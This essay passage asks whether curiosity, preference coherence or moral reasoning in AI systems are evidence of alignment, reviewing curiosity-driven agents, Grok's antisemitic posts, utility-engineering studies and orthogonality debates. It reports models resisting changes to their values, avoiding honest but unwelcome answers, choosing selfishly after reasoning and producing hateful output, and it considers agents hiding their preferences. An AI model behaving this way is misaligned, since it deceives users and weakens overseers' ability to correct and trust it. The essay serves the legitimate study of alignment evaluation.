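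curiosity reward = (η / 2) × (distance between predicted and actual result)²

η scales the reward. The network learns from each result, so familiar places become predictable and stop giving rewards, and the agent has to go somewhere new to get more.

The program compares a summary of the picture rather than every pixel, because an agent comparing every pixel could spend forever watching leaves move in the wind. To learn what belongs in the summary, the program trains another network to infer what the agent did from the scenes before and after an action. Leaves don't help with this, so the summary tends to omit them.

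In a maze based on the video game *Doom*, a curious agent that started about 350 steps from its goal reached it in two thirds of its runs, while an ordinary agent never did. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that received no points got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying early would have limited what it could see.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with curiosity as their only reward. The agents scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program summarised the screen. In *Breakout*, where players break bricks with a ball, the agent avoided losing because losing would return it to the full wall of bricks it had seen many times. When curious agents controlled both sides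 of *Pong*, their rallies became so long that the game software broke down.

These results support Musk's premise that a curious agent will want to keep existing. But the agents avoided death only because it was boring, and Mario killed enemies because they were in the way. Curiosity alone produced skill and self-preservation, but no concern for anything the agents encountered. Nobody would expect a small game-playing program to have such concern, so the experiments can't prove that a more sophisticated curious AI would lack it.

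Burda and colleagues also suggest that curious agents scored so many points because game designers arrange levels so that players who look for new things make progress. In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random ones. Nobody has arranged the real world so that whatever an AI finds most novel will also be good for people.

### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for surprise has a well-known flaw. If the agent finds a television showing random static, it may do nothing but watch, because it can never predict the next picture and so the static is always surprising.

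The table uses invented prediction errors to show the problem and one possible solution:

| Visit | Error in a new room | Error watching static | Improvement in the room | Improvement with static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 32 | 7 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors earns 32 from the static and only 15 from the room. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions earns nothing from the static. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement, but improvement has been difficult to measure efficiently.

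Burda and colleagues put a virtual television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably. Pathak's method for ignoring leaves doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's own actions cause the unpredictable pictures. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this setup as giving the agent a remote control.

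The flaw can appear without a television. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game software sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided this by training their agent to predict how a fixed, randomly generated neural network would respond to what was on the screen. The network always gives the same response to the same picture, so the agent can learn to predict it, and large errors usually mean that the picture is new. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Once it had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often began taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect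 that dangerous situations stayed novel because the agent had rarely survived long enough to see them.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to rewarding improvement. One network predicts what will happen, and another estimates how large the first network's error would have been before the latest round of learning. The reward is the difference between that estimate and the current error. They tested the method in a simulation of a car that has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and added an action that produced random observations. An agent using Pathak's method explored 91% of the possible states without the noise, but only 13% with it. The new agent explored 77% without the noise and 67% with it.

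These experiments are relevant to Musk because he hasn't said exactly what a maximally curious AI would maximise. If it maximises surprise, random noise could reward it more than people do. Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to be best satisfied by something people would find boring. If the AI maximises improvement instead, it will ignore the noise, but may lose interest in people once it has learned what it can from them. Similarly, when Pathak's agent got stuck in a difficult level of *Super Mario Bros.*, its curiosity reward fell almost to zero and it gradually stopped exploring.

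People may be inventive enough to stay interesting indefinitely, but neither reward depends on whether the people being studied are happy, free or in pain.

Curiosity for its own sake would also be a poor test of alignment, because an aligned AI and a misaligned one would give up about the same amount by spending an hour studying beetles for no further purpose.

### Grok in July 2025

Musk's plan also requires developers to make an AI curious and truthful, and Alexander doubts they can do so reliably. Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and the AI explores lost Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test. The AI might have the kind of curiosity the company wanted, or it might have one of many other goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour later.

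On 8 July 2025, two years after Musk said he wanted xAI's AI to be maximally truth-seeking, the company's chatbot Grok attacked Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that xAI deleted most of the more offensive posts. The next day, Musk launched Grok 4 and called it the smartest AI in the world. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

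This incident doesn't refute Musk's theory, which is about what an AI would do if it really were curious and truth-seeking. Grok's antisemitic posts didn't come from a careful search for the truth, so they are evidence that xAI had failed to make Grok truth-seeking, not that truth-seeking leads to hatred. One public failure also can't show how often Grok behaved badly, or whether it behaved worse than it would have with a different aim.

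But Musk can't use this defence every time. If he waits until an AI behaves badly to decide that it wasn't truth-seeking, no behaviour could count against his theory. He would need to measure truth-seeking first and then check whether AIs with more of it treat people better than equally capable ones with less.

The incident is stronger evidence of how the plan works in practice. A company can announce truth-seeking as its aim and still release a model that spreads hateful falsehoods, so the announcement is very weak evidence about the model. After the posts, xAI said it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. This ban is a moral rule chosen by the company, and Musk had hoped curiosity would make such rules unnecessary.

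## Coherent preferences

Unlike Musk's plan, which is about what an AI tries to find out, coherence is about whether the things an AI wants fit together. Coherence would benefit an agent with bad aims as well as one with good aims, although it seems a good trait for an AI to have because people find it easier to trust someone whose choices follow a pattern.

Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences coherent when they meet both conditions, because a utility function can then describe them:

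U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y

Only the order of the numbers matters, so an agent that assigns 3, 2 and 1 to holidays in Rome, Paris and Oslo has the same preferences as one that assigns 90, 5 and 4.

Two more conditions apply to gambles. Independence means that an agent that prefers Rome to Paris also prefers a coin toss between Rome and Oslo to a coin toss between Paris and Oslo. Continuity means that an agent that ranks Rome above Paris and Paris above Oslo prefers a gamble between Rome and Oslo to a certain Paris if the chance of Rome is high enough, and prefers Paris if that chance is low enough. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if it chooses as though it were maximising expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

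### Paying to go round in a circle

An agent with intransitive preferences can lose money on trades that it welcomes. Suppose an agent rents storage at site A and has 30 coins. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 coin to move to a site it prefers. A landlord who owns all three sites offers it one move at a time:

| Move | From | To | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A | 30 |
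| 1 | A | C | 29 |
| 2 | C | B | 28 |
| 3 | B | A | 27 |

The agent is back at A with three fewer coins, even though it considered every move an improvement. After ten rounds it has no coins left. Philosophers call this a money pump.

An agent with circular preferences can lose money whatever its goals are. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and loses 3 coins each time it trades around the circle. A benevolent agent that buys vaccines at 1 coin a dose can then buy three fewer doses per round. A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, can buy three fewer reels of wire at 1 coin a reel. Both would do better if they reversed any one of the three preferences, even if neither values consistency for its own sake. If capable misaligned systems remove such circles as reliably as aligned ones do, the likelihood ratio for transitive preferences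 is 1, so finding them in a capable system is not evidence that it is aligned.

The incentive is only as strong as the risk of meeting such a landlord. An agent that remembers the last round could also keep its preferences and refuse to trade. But both qualifications apply equally to the two agents.

### An egg and a wedding album

Many writers on AI safety go further and claim that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent will risk needless losses unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. They infer that advanced AI will act as one. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern needlessly bad choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

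Thornley's criticism focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. An agent can choose between two options without meeting this condition. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one gap has incomplete preferences.

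An agent with gaps might also fall for a money pump, but its preferences don't force it to make the trades. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it might swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then swap the album for the egg, and it would have lost a dollar. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone. Thornley argues that this rule stops every money pump that relies on gaps. The agent never has to act against its preferences to follow the rule, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

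Johan Gustafsson takes the opposite view in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. But a capable AI might not meet those requirements. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Another reply is that the protective rule would gradually close the gaps in the agent's preferences. Each option the agent turns down restricts its later choices, so it might end up behaving as if it had ranked everything. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that this needn't happen. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and may follow any acceptable plan that wasn't worse than another plan it could have chosen earlier. It avoids needless losses, and its gaps stay open if no new options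 appear. If new options do appear, its preferences can become more complete only up to a permanent limit.

A commenter under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan when switched on and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. The commenter is right that someone watching a single journey couldn't tell the difference. A designer might still care about the difference, since Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to build an agent that doesn't resist shutdown.

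Thornley seems right that nobody has proved advanced agents must have complete preferences. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* likewise argues that an agent can be rational over a series of choices even if it can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari. But this doesn't make coherence a sign of alignment, because the protective rule would work just as well for an agent with terrible aims. Completeness might even be slightly more common in misaligned agents. A paperclip maximiser can rank every outcome by counting paperclips, while an agent that cares about health, liberty and friendship may be unable to compare some outcomes.

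### Kayaks, poverty and human lives

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and global poverty falling by 10%. They presented the pairs in both orders in case the order affected the answer.

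They then looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because three answers can come out in eight ways and two of those are circular. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest. One circle is enough for a money pump, however, so even a low rate could leave a model open to one. There are about 20.7 million sets of three among 500 outcomes, so a rate of 1% would mean about 200,000 circles.

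The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. The fitted utility functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

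But some of these coherent preferences were objectionable. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, though they were more averse to coercive power.

GPT-4o never stated the ten-to-one rate. Mazeika and colleagues inferred it from many separate choices by fitting a curve for each country, where N is the number of lives:

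U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life there has the same utility as ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The rate therefore depends on the curves as well as the answers, and it may not predict what GPT-4o would do if lives were really at stake. But the rate is not incoherent, because an agent can value one life as much as ten others with perfect consistency.

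The researchers also tried changing a model's values by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it chose its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. The model therefore kept most of its tendency to act on its preferences even though those preferences had changed. This is only one model, but we would expect this result if that tendency doesn't depend on having good values.

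A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Circular preferences again became rarer as capability rose. But coherent preferences can include a preference for evading unwelcome truths. The models strongly preferred to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about one time in seven.

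### One ranking or several

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that when developers train AI on human choices between A and B, the forced choice hides preferential gaps, where a person can't compare the two options. A fully rational person can look irrational if they have to choose in such cases, and the same could be true of a model.

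A model might also have more than one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. If a model has a single ranking and its choices vary from it only at random, then a model that usually chooses x over y and y over z should choose x over z at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. For nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule more often than chance could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would have the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

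The explanation Chawla and colleagues propose comes from the theory of voting. Suppose a model has three rankings, each perfectly consistent, and uses one at random whenever it answers:

| Ranking, best first | x or y? | y or z? | z or x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | y | x |
| y, z, x | y | y | z |
| z, x, y | x | z | z |
| Most common answer | x | y | z |

A model that switches between several consistent rankings can choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. Its most frequent answers are then circular, although none of its rankings is. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. In the runaway-car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to predict the choices of Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B required the equivalent of nearly five and human answers about two and a half.

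Conflicting values can't fully explain the inconsistency, because the models were also inconsistent about the sizes of cities. But if a model does switch between moral rankings, its answers could look reasonable on average while some users get answers based on a much worse ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports milder inconsistency. Most of the models' moral choices fitted a single ranking, but no model's choices were transitive in all 12 sets of stories.

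### Making an outcome better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes reveals much, because fitting one is easy. They ask whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves for each model, each showing how often the seven versions of one outcome won against one of the 30. A curve passes if the share of wins never falls from one version to the next. For example, a curve with wins of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%. They call the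 share of curves that pass "strict monotonicity".

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning, in which a model works through the question before answering, greatly improved the results of all three GPT-5.4 models but worsened those of GLM-4.5. Larger models were not always more coherent. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning, below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (74.3%) and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%). The models could tell which rungs were better, choosing the higher of two about 97% of the time, but they became inconsistent when they compared the rungs with something else.

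The test is harsh in that a dip at any one of six steps fails the whole curve. If dips were independent, GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% would mean it got about 91.5% of the steps right, which is far from perfect but not chaotic.

The test is also lenient, because a flat curve never falls and therefore passes. A model that ignored the ladders and always chose the other outcome would score 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a reliable upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Some flat curves are sensible, since no improvement to a kayak should outweigh a human life. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

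A preferential gap could also make a model fail. Someone who can't compare the egg with the album might choose the egg over the album on one occasion and the album over the egg plus a dollar on another. Ajayi and colleagues note that the models' choices were usually decisive, but this doesn't rule out a preferential gap. The researchers used a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model answer the same question in nearly the same way every time, so an arbitrary choice could look decisive too.

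### Making the same mistake twice

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they are a mess. They had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers are spread around their average. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". Here is how it works for invented answers to a question whose right answer is 10:

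| Four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

They applied versions of this formula to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The models' mistakes were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their mistakes were less consistent.

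This is compatible with the finding that reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues looked at attempts that happened to run long, perhaps because the model was not making progress. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

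Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were at least as erratic as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If total error falls from 100 to 10 and variance falls from 50 to 8, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

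Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. This is plausible for tasks like theirs, with agreed right answers. But they worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. A model that has thoroughly learned the wrong goal would make very consistent mistakes, which science questions are unlikely to reveal.

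### Does coherence come with capability?

The three main studies use similar words for different properties:

| Study | What it compares | What counts as coherent | What could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices within a fixed list | Few circles | A consistent ranking of lives by nationality |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Choices as an outcome improves | Wins that never fall | Ignoring the improvement |
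| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated attempts at a task | The same mistake each time | Being reliably wrong |

A model that always chose the option with the longer description would not care about anything, yet it would be coherent according to two of the studies and incoherent according to the third. Its preferences would never be circular, because lengths can be put in order, and it would make the same mistakes every time it took a multiple-choice exam. But it would fail many of the tests that rank outcomes from worse to better, because a better outcome may take fewer words to describe.

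The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. More capable models seem to have fewer circular preferences, but they don't reliably extend those preferences to improved outcomes, and their mistakes aren't always more consistent. Greater capability doesn't yet reliably make models more coherent in general.

The money pump argument may help to explain this. It gives an agent a reason to be consistent where inconsistency leads to losses, and a chatbot in training probably loses nothing by having inconsistent preferences about kayaks. Training on long tasks might make models much more consistent about the goals of those tasks, but none of these studies tested that directly.

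The studies also didn't compare aligned models with equally capable misaligned ones, so they can't show whether coherence indicates alignment.

### Would you trust an incoherent agent?

Ajayi and colleagues think that trusting an agent requires confidence that its values are reasonable and coherent. If you can't predict an agent's choice in one situation from its choice in a similar one, you can't rely on it, however good the first choice was. This matters for every test of alignment because an examiner might see a few thousand answers and have to predict millions more. Good answers are much weaker evidence if the model's values change from one question to the next. Coherence can make other evidence more informative, unless the model is consistently hiding its preferences.

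But coherence also makes a misaligned system more dangerous, just as coolness makes Kant's villain more dangerous. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if the agent loses track of its goal at any of them. An agent with a 90% chance of staying on course at each step will finish the plan about 12% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, it will finish about 82% of the time. The improvement is the same whether the plan is to cure malaria or to disable a country's power grid.

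An incoherent AI can still be dangerous, though. An agent that does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times in a million tasks, even if it never pursues a bad goal for long. The argument from trust is therefore correct in that a safe AI needs some coherence, but being required for alignment does not make coherence an indicator of it.

Someone can also be trustworthy without being able to rank every option. Being unable to choose between a scuba holiday and a safari doesn't make a friend less trustworthy, but keeping secrets only some of the time does. For an AI, consistency about deceiving or harming people matters far more than consistency about whether it prefers parrots to kayaks, and an overall coherence score can hide the difference.

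Ajayi and colleagues hope developers will eventually use their method as a training reward to make agents more coherent. A reward for consistency alone would not train GPT-4o to stop valuing one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, and might make it apply that ratio more reliably.

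## Rationality and moral understanding

GPT-4o could rank lives by nationality with perfect consistency and still be wrong about what those lives are worth. It would have to question its own values to notice the mistake. Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to question its values and become good as a result. If they are right, rationality is strong evidence of alignment.

"Reasoning" can mean at least three things. An official planning a dam reasons about means when working out how to build it cheaply, about facts when working out how many homes the reservoir will flood, and about what to value when deciding whether cheap electricity is worth losing those homes. Someone who is very good at the first two may be bad at the third or never try it.

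### How far intelligence and goals can come apart

The orthogonality thesis is about the first two kinds. By "intelligence", Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he holds that nearly any level of it could go with nearly any final goal. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at planning.

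The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Believing that a medicine will cure an infection gets people to take it only if they want to be cured. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and still need some desire to make it act on them. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be very intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

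Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but admits that it is false if taken literally. An AI that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that takes twenty years to check what its goal is can't do much about it. That leaves two more careful versions:

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is simple enough to use and doesn't mention intelligence | Many ordinary goals that no intelligent agent could have |
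| Weaker | High intelligence puts very few limits on an agent's goals | Evidence that intelligence rules out most bad goals |

Armstrong argues for the restricted version in theory, but only for the weaker one for AIs that people could build. He points out that anyone who denies that an efficient agent could have a certain goal must also claim that a rich society with a million years and every incentive to build such an agent would fail, which is hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips.

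But both versions are about what is possible, while the likelihood ratio depends on what is common. The fact that a surgeon can be a murderer doesn't mean surgeons are as likely as anyone else to be murderers. A critic could therefore accept the thesis and still argue that intelligence usually comes with good goals. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong's examples, which include the vindictive Isaac Newton and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who became a bomber, point the other way. Neither list is a fair sample, and even a real correlation among scientists would be weak evidence about AI, because scientists share human biology and a human upbringing.

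### If moral truths move whoever sees them

The most ambitious opposing view goes back to Plato. On J. L. Mackie's reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes, Plato's philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because they know what goodness is, and this knowledge alone makes them pursue it whatever else they want. An AI like that wouldn't need alignment training. Contemporary philosophers reject the idea that moral knowledge always wins, but a more modest argument has serious defenders. Dung takes it from Olle Häggström:

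1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. A good enough reasoner can know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first claim, moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the third, internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

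Another argument is that moral ability and general ability may develop together. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to the ethically important features of a situation may have a common basis, so it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. It would be odd if an AI could rethink physics but couldn't question a goal such as making more paperclips.

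Dung answers that a superintelligence could rethink its goal but, like the robot that wants only to play chess, might have no motive to change it. He replies to Häggström that internalism is a claim about what counts as a genuine moral judgement. Internalists can accept that a superintelligence might say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. They would say that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, so internalism doesn't rule out the danger.

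This answer works well against internalism. An examiner would have to know what motivates an AI before certifying that its moral judgements were genuine, just as they would have to know its goals before calling it courageous. Dung's reply about motives is less secure, because it assumes an AI with a single fixed goal. A language model trained on human writing may have many half-formed motives, including a wish to do the right thing, and an argument could strengthen that wish. *The domain of orthogonality* also argues, against Bostrom, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence.

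### Knowing what hurts

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else is feeling, from compassionate empathy, which includes being moved to help. A con artist needs cognitive empathy to pick a lonely victim and keep the victim's trust, but compassionate empathy would ruin the con. A moral quiz such as ETHICS, where scores rise with general ability, is closer to a test of cognitive empathy.

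Philosophers who deny that moral judgement motivates by itself often appeal to the amoralist, a person who knows what is right and doesn't care. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and depressed people as their usual examples. A depressed person who normally cares about a sick friend may judge that they ought to visit but feel no urge to go. So even good people may know what is right without being motivated to do it.

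Some virtue theorists reply that anyone who sees the whole situation properly will be moved to act, so a person who isn't moved has missed something. Even if they are right, this makes little difference to an examiner, because both sides accept that someone could pass every written test of ethics and remain unmoved. They disagree only about whether that person fully understood the answers.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

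Bostrom and most of his critics assume that a rational agent has final goals and looks for ways to achieve them. Peli Grietzer rejects this in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), arguing that rational people follow practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, in which the means and the end are hard to separate. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, which tends to lead to more excellent mathematics. She doesn't choose a quantity of good mathematics to maximise and then consider every possible way of producing it.

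Grietzer's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly". Scientists who wanted only to maximise belief in the truth might use propaganda, bribery and fraud against colleagues they thought were wrong. Science works better when they try to spread the truth by doing good science. Similarly, someone who values honesty should promote it honestly. Grietzer gives a rough rule for choosing an action *a*:

value of *a* = f(how x-like *a* is) + g(how x-like the agent's later actions will probably be)

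Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose x is honesty, f can't exceed 10 and g can't exceed 3. These figures are invented:

| Option | f, honesty now | g, honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the whole truth | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Leave out a minor detail, and gain a chance to teach others to be honest | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Tell a huge lie, and gain the power to make everyone honest | 0 | 3 | 3 |

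The agent will accept a little dishonesty now for much more honesty later, but it won't tell a huge lie for any future benefit. An agent that simply maximised future honesty would tell the huge lie if that led to enough honesty later.

To apply the rule, someone still has to decide what counts as part of a practice. Opening a programming tool is presumably part of doing mathematics. Grietzer asks whether harvesting the Earth for computing power would be too, and calls such questions complex. He proposes to solve this by adding virtues that apply to everything an agent does, so that an AI would also do its mathematics kindly, honestly and respectfully.

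Bad practices can also sustain themselves. An empire that conquers a province can use its soldiers to conquer the next one, so conquering is a very effective way to promote conquest. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves. His theory may describe a safer kind of agent, but developers would still have to choose which practice the agent promotes.

The three views therefore predict different things about a very capable AI:

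| View | What a very capable AI would be like | What skill at moral reasoning would show |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | It could understand ethics perfectly and want almost anything | Very little, unless training happened to link the two |
| Moral truths motivate | It would feel some pull towards what is right, even if its developers disagreed | A good deal, if the understanding was genuine |
| Grietzer's practices | It could be stable and effective without maximising anything | Little by itself, since the important thing is how it acts |

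### Does thinking longer make models behave better?

Researchers can now test a small part of this dispute, because they can have a language model answer at once or reason first.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a game in which four players each decide whether to put their points into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among them. If each player has 100 points and everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200. But each player gets back only half of their own contribution, so a selfish player keeps the 100 and still takes a share of what the others put in.

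GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered directly, but in 33% of games when the researchers had it work through 15 steps first. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, contributed in 20 of 100. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 games, while its reasoning version contributed in 2. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740.

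These results show that reasoning can make a model more selfish without making it wiser, since the o1 groups ended up poorer. But reasoning doesn't always have this effect, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 games without extended reasoning and 93 with it. GPT-4o also wrote its own list of steps, which in one example ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". It may have treated the game as calling for a selfish player and then worked out how to play well. All these models are old by late-2026 standards.

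Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found the opposite effect, with models becoming more honest after reasoning. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models recommended an honest or a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 64 sentences. They favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and more often after reasoning. Longer reasoning generally increased honesty further, although the length made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

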